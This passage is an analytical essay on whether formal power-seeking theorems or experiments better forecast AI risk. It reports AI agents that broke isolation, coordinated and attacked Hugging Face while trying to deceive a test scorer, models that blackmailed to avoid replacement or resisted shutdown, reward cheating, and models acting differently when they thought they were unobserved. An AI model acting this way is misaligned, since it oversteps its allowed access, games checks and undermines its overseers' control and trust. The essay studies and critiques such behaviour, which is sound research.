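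Such results are hard to interpret. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theoretical framework, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

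In the blackmail experiment, a single transcript of a model threatening a supervisor is memorable, but it doesn't show what caused the threat. Learning about the cause takes a comparison, such as running the experiment again without the conflict of goals. The theorems could help researchers design these comparisons, since they suggest varying the goal, the number of options and how much the agent cares about the future. They could be useful in this way even if they describe language models badly.

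### The Hugging Face break-in

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data to prove that it had broken into a program. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. Within days, hundreds were attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

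METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

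The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that the test's developers had unintentionally made impossible. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed that the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. Much of what they did next was an effort to deceive or tamper with this check, which OpenAI had apparently not included.

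The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The Decoder had earlier reported OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal the answers. The attack looks much the same from outside under either motive, so Wijk and colleagues had to read the agents' reasoning closely to tell which it was.

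The agents sought power, in the ordinary sense of the word, because they thought it would help them get a passing score. Nobody had asked them to gain access to another company's systems, recruit helpers or falsify records of their own work, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task. This is better evidence of instrumental power-seeking than the test in which GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker, because the testers in that case had set up the task to see whether the model could acquire resources.

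Some of the behaviour goes beyond the theorems, which describe a single agent with a single fixed goal. One agent acted as an organiser and sent hundreds of assignments. Agents also took part in experiments that risked failure on their own task because the results could help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would need a reason to take such risks. Some of these agents already believed that the scorer would disqualify them, so they may have had less to lose.

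The investigation also provides little evidence about shutdown, the subject of the best-known theorem. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but the investigators did not examine how agents behaved as their runs ended.

The theorems did not predict the break-in, though they had been in print for years. They fit it in the loose sense that access and information are useful for many goals, but Omohundro's 2008 essay fits it equally well. A prediction would have had to specify in advance the conditions under which agents would do this, or roughly how many would. Nobody could have derived the figure of 700 agents out of tens of thousands from "at least half of the reshuffled reward functions".

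Two other facts would have been more useful to a forecaster. Impossible tasks are a well-known way to get AI models to cheat, because an honest attempt can't earn a passing score. Reinforcement learning can also make a model more sensitive to its grader, as Apollo Research and OpenAI found with o3. Both facts concern these agents' particular goal and the situation OpenAI put them in, so they don't require any assumption about most goals.

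As evidence about the theorems, the attack is also closer to one case than to 700 separate ones. The agents ran on a small number of models, were all trying to pass the same test, and influenced one another through the message board.

The account of their motives is also limited. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, too many and too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They could not run experiments on the internal model chiefly responsible. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they report that they disclosed every redaction important to their conclusions. They also had to infer motives from what the agents under study wrote while reasoning, which may not fully record what drove them.

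According to The Decoder, Anthropic had reported incidents similar to the break-in, in which agents escaped their restrictions to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR has called on companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents and how training and deployment gave rise to them. Such investigations could eventually show whether agents with quite different goals turn to the same means, which a single incident cannot show.

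### When low risk comes from limited capabilities

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its reasons were that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from less pervasive misalignment.

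In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with much of its reasoning. They thought the risk was probably low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

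If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against the argument from power-seeking. A system that expects a bid for power to fail has a reason to cooperate, whatever its goals are. Similarly, the patient agent accepts shutdown more often when it has little chance of reaching the room. People who have seen only a weak system could easily mistake its caution for good values.

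But this reasoning can also shield the theorems from any contrary evidence, if someone counts resistance as confirmation and attributes every case of compliance to weakness. A fair test would need systems that could resist with little risk, knew that they could, and had goals that extended beyond the current task. If such systems reliably accepted shutdown under many different goals, that would be strong evidence that the theorems are a poor guide to trained AI.

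### Which observations support the theorems?

Some observations fit the theorems' mechanism better than others. In that mechanism, an agent keeps its options open because doing so helps it achieve a goal.

| Observation | Bearing on the mechanism | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models avoid shutdown during a task and accept it afterwards | Supports it, weakly | Staying on helped only while the task was unfinished, though confusion about instructions also played a part |
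| Agents attack Hugging Face | Supports it | They sought access and information in order to pass a test |
| Models leak documents | Better explained otherwise | The leak served the assigned goal directly |
| Models use blackmail to avoid replacement by a model with the same priorities | Mostly better explained otherwise | Replacement would have served the goal, unless the model distrusted the company |
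| Models protect other models | Better explained otherwise | Nobody had given them a goal that this would serve |
| Gemini complies even when it will be replaced | Cannot tell | The instruction to comply may have outweighed any preference |
| Instrumental reasoning rises and then falls in Olmo's training | Cannot tell | The benchmark measures written answers, and the judges often disagreed |
| Anthropic's models pose a low risk at present | Cannot tell | Limited capabilities could hide a willingness to seek power |

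Both supporting observations are equally good evidence for Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument. The theorems add a claim about how many goals favour keeping options open. Neither observation tests that claim, because goals varied little among the maths solvers and among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

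## How much should a theorem count beside an experiment?

Turner's theorems hold in every Markov decision process that meets their conditions, and no experiment on a language model can change that. But a prediction about real AI systems also requires *bridging assumptions*, which connect the agent in the mathematical model to the systems that companies build. Anyone who doubts those assumptions has reason to discount the prediction, even if they accept the proof.

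### What has to hold outside the model

The power-seeking theorems need four bridging assumptions:

- The system pursues a goal, so its behaviour follows from a fairly consistent ranking of outcomes.
- Real goals are spread roughly as in the count, so training doesn't strongly favour the goals that lead a system to accept shutdown.
- The real environment has the required structure. Staying on gives the system more outcomes that it cares about, in a pattern that lets the proof's swaps work, and the system cares about outcomes that far ahead.
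- The power in question is power over people, so an AI system that keeps its own options open takes options away from humans.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) examine the assumption about goals and argue that a trained model almost never does exactly what its training objective rewards, for three reasons. The network may be unable to represent the best behaviour, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best settings. Each can only add to the total error, so a model matches its objective perfectly only if all three are zero.

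Maier and colleagues then use instrumental convergence to argue that developers need a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They think the gap between what developers want and what a model does could become harmful as developers optimise the model harder, and that a capable model would resist correction. One of the two formal works they cite for instrumental convergence is Turner's 2021 paper, which is about agents that pursue their objective perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper drops that requirement and would have fitted their argument better.

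Small errors in judging rewards may not change what an agent does. The patient agent in the earlier example faces rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0, and if it misjudges each by less than 2, its choice does not change in any of the 24 assignments. But a model's errors are likely to be larger in situations unlike its training, and a real chance to escape human control would probably be such a situation.

The ambiguity of "disempowerment" also complicates the assumption about power over people. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three meanings of the word and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Turner's POWER, the ability to achieve a range of goals, matches none of the three.

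Thorstad thinks the underlying mistake is hoping to reach a strong conclusion about AI from almost no assumptions about it. A convincing argument would need specific claims about how developers design AI systems, what the systems can learn and where they are trained. It would be less general than the theorems but easier to check.

All four assumptions have to hold, so moderate doubt about each one leads to strong doubt that they all do. A forecaster who gives each assumption a 56 percent chance of being true, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all four about a 10 percent chance. To reach 80 percent, the forecaster would need to be about 95 percent sure of each.

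### An illustrative calculation

Let B be the claim that all four bridging assumptions hold. Suppose a forecaster thinks that if B is true, the informal argument makes harmful power-seeking 60 percent likely, and that the proof raises this to 90 percent. If B is false, the theorem is irrelevant. The forecaster still puts the chance at 20 percent, because AI systems could come to seek power in other ways, for instance if training rewarded it directly. These numbers are invented, but the formula for combining them is standard:

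P(harm) = P(B) × P(harm if B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(harm if not B)

If B has a probability of 0.1, the estimate before the proof is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. After the proof it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. If B has a probability of 0.8, the estimate rises from 0.52 to 0.76. Two forecasters who both accept the proof could therefore raise their estimates by 3 and 24 percentage points, because they assign different probabilities to B.

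The proof also matters less to people who already found the informal argument convincing. If someone began with an 85 percent probability of harm given B, instead of 60 percent, their overall probability of harm would rise only from 72 to 76 percent, even if they gave B an 80 percent chance of being true. The proof's central idea, swapping the rewards of two regions, is simple enough that many readers of Omohundro or Bostrom may already have been convinced.

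Reading a theorem can even lower an estimate. A proof has to state conditions that an informal argument can leave vague, and some readers will find those conditions less plausible than the argument had seemed. Suppose someone who has heard only the informal argument gives B a probability of 0.5, which makes the estimate 0.40. They then read the paper, accept the proof, and learn that it requires symmetries, patience and counting every reshuffled goal equally. If they lower B to 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.34.

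### Experiments need a bridge too

Now suppose researchers observe something that is three times as likely if harmful power-seeking is coming as if it isn't. An estimate of 0.24 corresponds to odds of 24 to 76, and tripling those odds gives 72 to 76, or a probability of about 0.49. For the forecaster with B at 0.1, this changes the estimate far more than the theorem did.

But the researchers tested a system that exists today, and the forecast is about a stronger one. Suppose the forecaster, having seen the result, thinks there is only an even chance that it is evidence about stronger systems. The estimate is 0.49 if it is and stays at 0.24 if it isn't, which averages to 0.36.

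| Probability of B | Estimate at the start | After the theorem | After an experiment that certainly carries over | After an experiment with an even chance of carrying over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

In the top row, an experiment with a one-in-eight chance of carrying over would count for slightly more than the theorem. In the bottom row, the theorem counts for as much as an experiment that is certain to carry over. People who argue about whether theory or experiment deserves more weight may therefore disagree about B, or about how much stronger systems will resemble present ones.

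Carrying a result over from one existing model to another is already hard, and nobody can yet check whether it holds for a model from 2030. When vigji tried to reproduce the o3 reward-seeking experiment with Olmo 3, the effect did not appear. The models differ in many ways, and vigji published the code, the training documents and every test output, so others can look for the reason.

An experiment can also change how much a theorem should count, by providing evidence about the bridging assumptions. If a result raised B from 0.1 to 0.3, the estimate that includes the theorem would rise from 0.27 to 0.41. The o3 experiment suggests that some trained systems do pursue something consistently, as the theorems require. But it also suggests that what they pursue depends closely on their training, which makes counting all goals equally less believable.

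### Amodei's objection

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people who predict an AI takeover have relied far too much on abstract reasoning. He objects in particular to the claim that training will inevitably lead powerful AI systems to seek power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

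Amodei attacks the argument that a model trained on a huge variety of tasks, from writing apps to designing drugs, will learn that gaining power helps with all of them and apply that lesson to the real world at humanity's expense. He replies that this mistakes a vague argument about incentives, full of hidden assumptions, for "definitive proof". He says that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often a neat story turns out to be wrong.

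This argument is about what AI systems learn in training, which Turner's theorems don't model. Even so, much of the criticism applies to how people have used the theorems. The papers state their mathematical conditions, but people who cite them in a case for AI risk often don't state the assumptions needed to apply them to real AI systems.

An especially important hidden assumption, according to Amodei, is that an AI model single-mindedly pursues one coherent, narrow goal. He says Anthropic's research has found that models are much more complicated. They pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from their training text, and later training seems mainly to select among them instead of giving the model a new goal. Later training can also teach a model *how* to do its work, so it needn't derive its methods from its goal alone.

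The theorems assume coherence, because they give the agent a single reward function, but they don't assume a narrow goal. A reward function can assign a different value to every state in the world, and most of the functions in Turner's count do something like that. Evidence that a model cares about different things in different conversations would therefore be a much more serious objection to the theorems than evidence that it cares about many things, which is no objection by itself.

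Amodei's experience at Anthropic provides some support for his distrust of first principles. In one experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and then began to misbehave in other ways. According to Amodei, it had decided it must be a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, and that doing so would help them understand the environments. Few people would have predicted that permission to cheat would make Claude behave better elsewhere, and counting reward functions gives no reason to expect it.

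Critics have called such experiments artificial, saying researchers trap a model into bad behaviour and then act surprised. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers might recognise only afterwards. He adds that the cheating experiment used environments from Anthropic's real training. Both points make it more likely that an alarming result would also occur outside the experiment.

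Amodei gives reasons to trust reassuring test results less than worrying ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that some of Anthropic's tests were tests. When researchers altered another model's beliefs so that it thought it was not being evaluated, it became more misaligned. Amodei also expects new problems to appear once AI systems become more powerful than people, because they will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they are doing. A forecaster should therefore not assume that good and bad results hold equally well outside the tests.

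Amodei still takes the danger seriously. In his more moderate version of the argument, models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, and some will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. A model might pick up the idea of rebellion from science fiction or have a power-hungry personality. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem or on a claim about most goals. It is easier to believe because its claims are weaker, but it does little to help a forecaster decide whether the probability is 2 percent or 40 percent.

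### The reply from markets and biology

In an online discussion of the essay, one commenter called Amodei's reasoning a non sequitur. The commenter said that instrumental convergence describes real patterns in economics, biology, computer security and many kinds of human conflict, and that models based on it make useful predictions there. If it doesn't predict the behaviour of present AI systems, the commenter argued, that is because they are not yet very powerful. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay good in many respects but objected that it dismisses logical arguments about physical consequences as science fiction or religion.

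The objection about style is fair, because an argument can read like science fiction and still be sound. The evidence from markets and biology is harder to weigh. A company that never builds up reserves is more likely to go bankrupt, and an animal that ignores food and danger will probably die before it has young. The survivors look like resource seekers because competition has removed the others. The power-seeking theorems include neither selection nor competitors, so this evidence supports a claim about what competition produces, not one about how many goals favour power.

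Something similar could still happen to AI systems, since training and the market both select them. Whether this selection favors power-seeking depends on which tasks developers reward and which products customers buy.

Another participant defended a position like Amodei's. An AI that writes software might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program, but if training has shaped it to write code and not to maximise the probability that the code gets written, it will think about code. Similarly, a person can accept that an argument for seizing power is logically valid and feel no wish to act on it. The participant thought that current language models work mostly in this way, but admitted that people clearly also plan backwards from goals, as they must to land on the Moon.

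The first commenter replied that it doesn't matter how any particular AI works, because choosing actions by their results is so effective that a system which doesn't do it will be too weak for what people want, or someone will build a stronger one that does. This may be right in the long run, but the argument is now a prediction about what people will choose to build. It also needs a further step to reach power-seeking, because a system can plan effectively towards a goal that includes leaving people in charge.

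A third participant complained that the whole exchange was ungrounded philosophy until somebody measured how well each theory matches reality. That is a lot to expect of a comment thread, but such measurements were missing. The first commenter listed several fields in which the idea works but gave no measure of how well it works in any of them.

### Systems that nobody has built

The best reason to keep using theory is that some questions can't be studied any other way. Researchers can't run an experiment on a superintelligent system before someone builds it, and if it were dangerous enough, they might not get to learn from the result.

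Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 report that evidence about future risks relies on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. So they still count theory as a kind of evidence, although that edition dropped the mathematical argument for power-seeking.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues also find an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards, so testing doesn't remove the dilemma.

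We can't experiment on future AI systems, but that doesn't make every theory about them credible. An engineer can calculate whether an unbuilt bridge will stand because people have measured the strength of steel and compared earlier calculations with real bridges. Researchers could test a theory of AI motivation in the same way, by checking whether it predicts how today's systems change as developers alter their training, before anyone relies on it for much stronger ones. Experimenters need theory as well, since they can't extend a result to a stronger system without some account of why it occurred.

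How much the theorem matters to a government also depends on what a precaution costs. A precaution that would certainly prevent the harm is worth taking if its cost, as a share of the loss it prevents, is below the probability of the harm. For the forecaster with B at 0.1, the theorem raises that probability from 24 to 27 percent, so it changes the decision only when the precaution's cost is between 24 and 27 percent of the loss. With B at 0.8, the range is 52 to 76 percent, so the theorem could affect many more decisions, but only about very expensive measures.

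Amodei and Thorstad both want the response to match the evidence. Amodei supports laws that require AI companies to disclose their tests and the problems they find, with stricter rules if stronger evidence of danger emerges. Thorstad thinks the unusual political attention to existential risk from AI calls for an equally strong argument, and that the argument from power-seeking is not yet strong enough. In the calculation, transparency laws count as a low-burden precaution, which a government could justify at 0.24 or well below it.

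### What makes a formal result worth more

Every model leaves things out. Physicists often ignore friction when they calculate how a ball rolls down a slope, which works because they know how friction changes the answer and can add it back. Ngo and Turner's dispute over the spherical cow was about whether anyone could make a similar correction for optimal agents. A false assumption does little harm if the conclusion barely depends on it, so it is important to find out which assumptions matter to the conclusion.

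One way to test whether a conclusion depends on a model's simplifying assumptions is to change them. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins recommended that ecologists study the same question with several models that simplify nature in different ways, and trust the conclusions that the models share. A conclusion that still holds after such changes is called *robust*.

*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) gives a good example of how fragile a formal result can be. In its economic model, a principal (such as an AI developer) trains an agent with different preferences. The principal chooses some situations to train and tells the agent what to do in them. The agent then adjusts its preferences to fit this training, while trying to stay close to its original ones, and follows its new preferences in all other situations.

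In the basic version, the principal does best to over-correct by demanding behaviour that goes further than what it wants. This moves the agent's preferences closer to what the principal wants in situations that training didn't cover. But if the agent could start with any preferences, the principal can no longer rely on training to generalise usefully. A more pessimistic principal may do best to under-correct, or not to train the agent at all.

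Gao and Wolitzky also ask whether it helps if the agent's preferences are easy to change, which they call corrigibility. Corrigibility helps when the principal knows what preferences the agent might have and full alignment is among them. Otherwise it can do harm. All these results are correct within the model, but a company that relied on only one of them could do the opposite of what its circumstances require.

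Realistic assumptions and robustness are not enough, because a theory can be flexible enough to fit whatever happens. A formal result deserves more weight if it also makes predictions that could turn out wrong. The toy model in *Physics of RL*, which links reward-seeking to varied training, predicts that the rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the more variety training needs before such reasoning takes over. Each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of this reasoning raises the variety needed by roughly the same factor. Researchers could test this by training models with different amounts of variety, and they might find no such pattern.

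A test can look more demanding than it is. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies the Price equation to AI. The equation is true by definition if "fitness" means how much each variant actually multiplies, so the toy experiment could only test whether reward can be used in place of fitness. Reward worked there, even though the reward function did not include the trait, but the setting was built to be simple.

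The table scores three formal results on these criteria: the two main power-seeking theorems and Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework Apollo Research published on 3 December 2026 for measuring training pressures.

| Criterion | 2021 theorem | 2022 theorem | Trait Selection Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic assumptions | Poor: perfect agents that always know what state they are in | Fair: agents can be far from perfect, but every setting still counts equally | Good: it describes actual training runs |
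| Robust when assumptions change | Poor: impatience or a different model of shutdown can reverse the result | Fair: it covers many kinds of agent, but the result depends on how outcomes are grouped | Fair so far: its authors checked it on several models and training methods |
| Predictions that could fail | Poor: it names no real system and no rate | Fair: it suggests that better exploration makes agents easier to retarget | Good: researchers can compare it with measured changes in a trait |

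The 2021 theorem's low score for robustness needs some qualification, because the 2022 paper showed that a similar result holds without the theorem's least realistic assumption, that agents act optimally. That is the kind of success Levins had in mind. But the result did not hold under the other changes. The patient agent's preference for the room disappears if the agent is impatient enough, or if designers replace the single shutdown state with five idle states whose rewards vary separately.

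The 2022 theorem's middling score for predictions comes mostly from the speculation around it. Researchers could test this speculation by training game-playing agents with several algorithms, swapping the rewards and checking whether the algorithms that explore better are easier to redirect. A negative result would not disprove the theorem, but it would weaken Turner and Tadepalli's forecast that better training methods will produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

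Trait Selection Decomposition does best partly because it has a different purpose. According to Apollo Research, discussion of why traits spread in training relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and measurements would give people common ground for testing them. But the framework is new and has not been independently checked, and it deals with traits in general, not specifically power over people. To forecast harmful power-seeking with it, researchers would have to define that trait, measure it during training on realistic tasks, and find out whether it persists after deployment.
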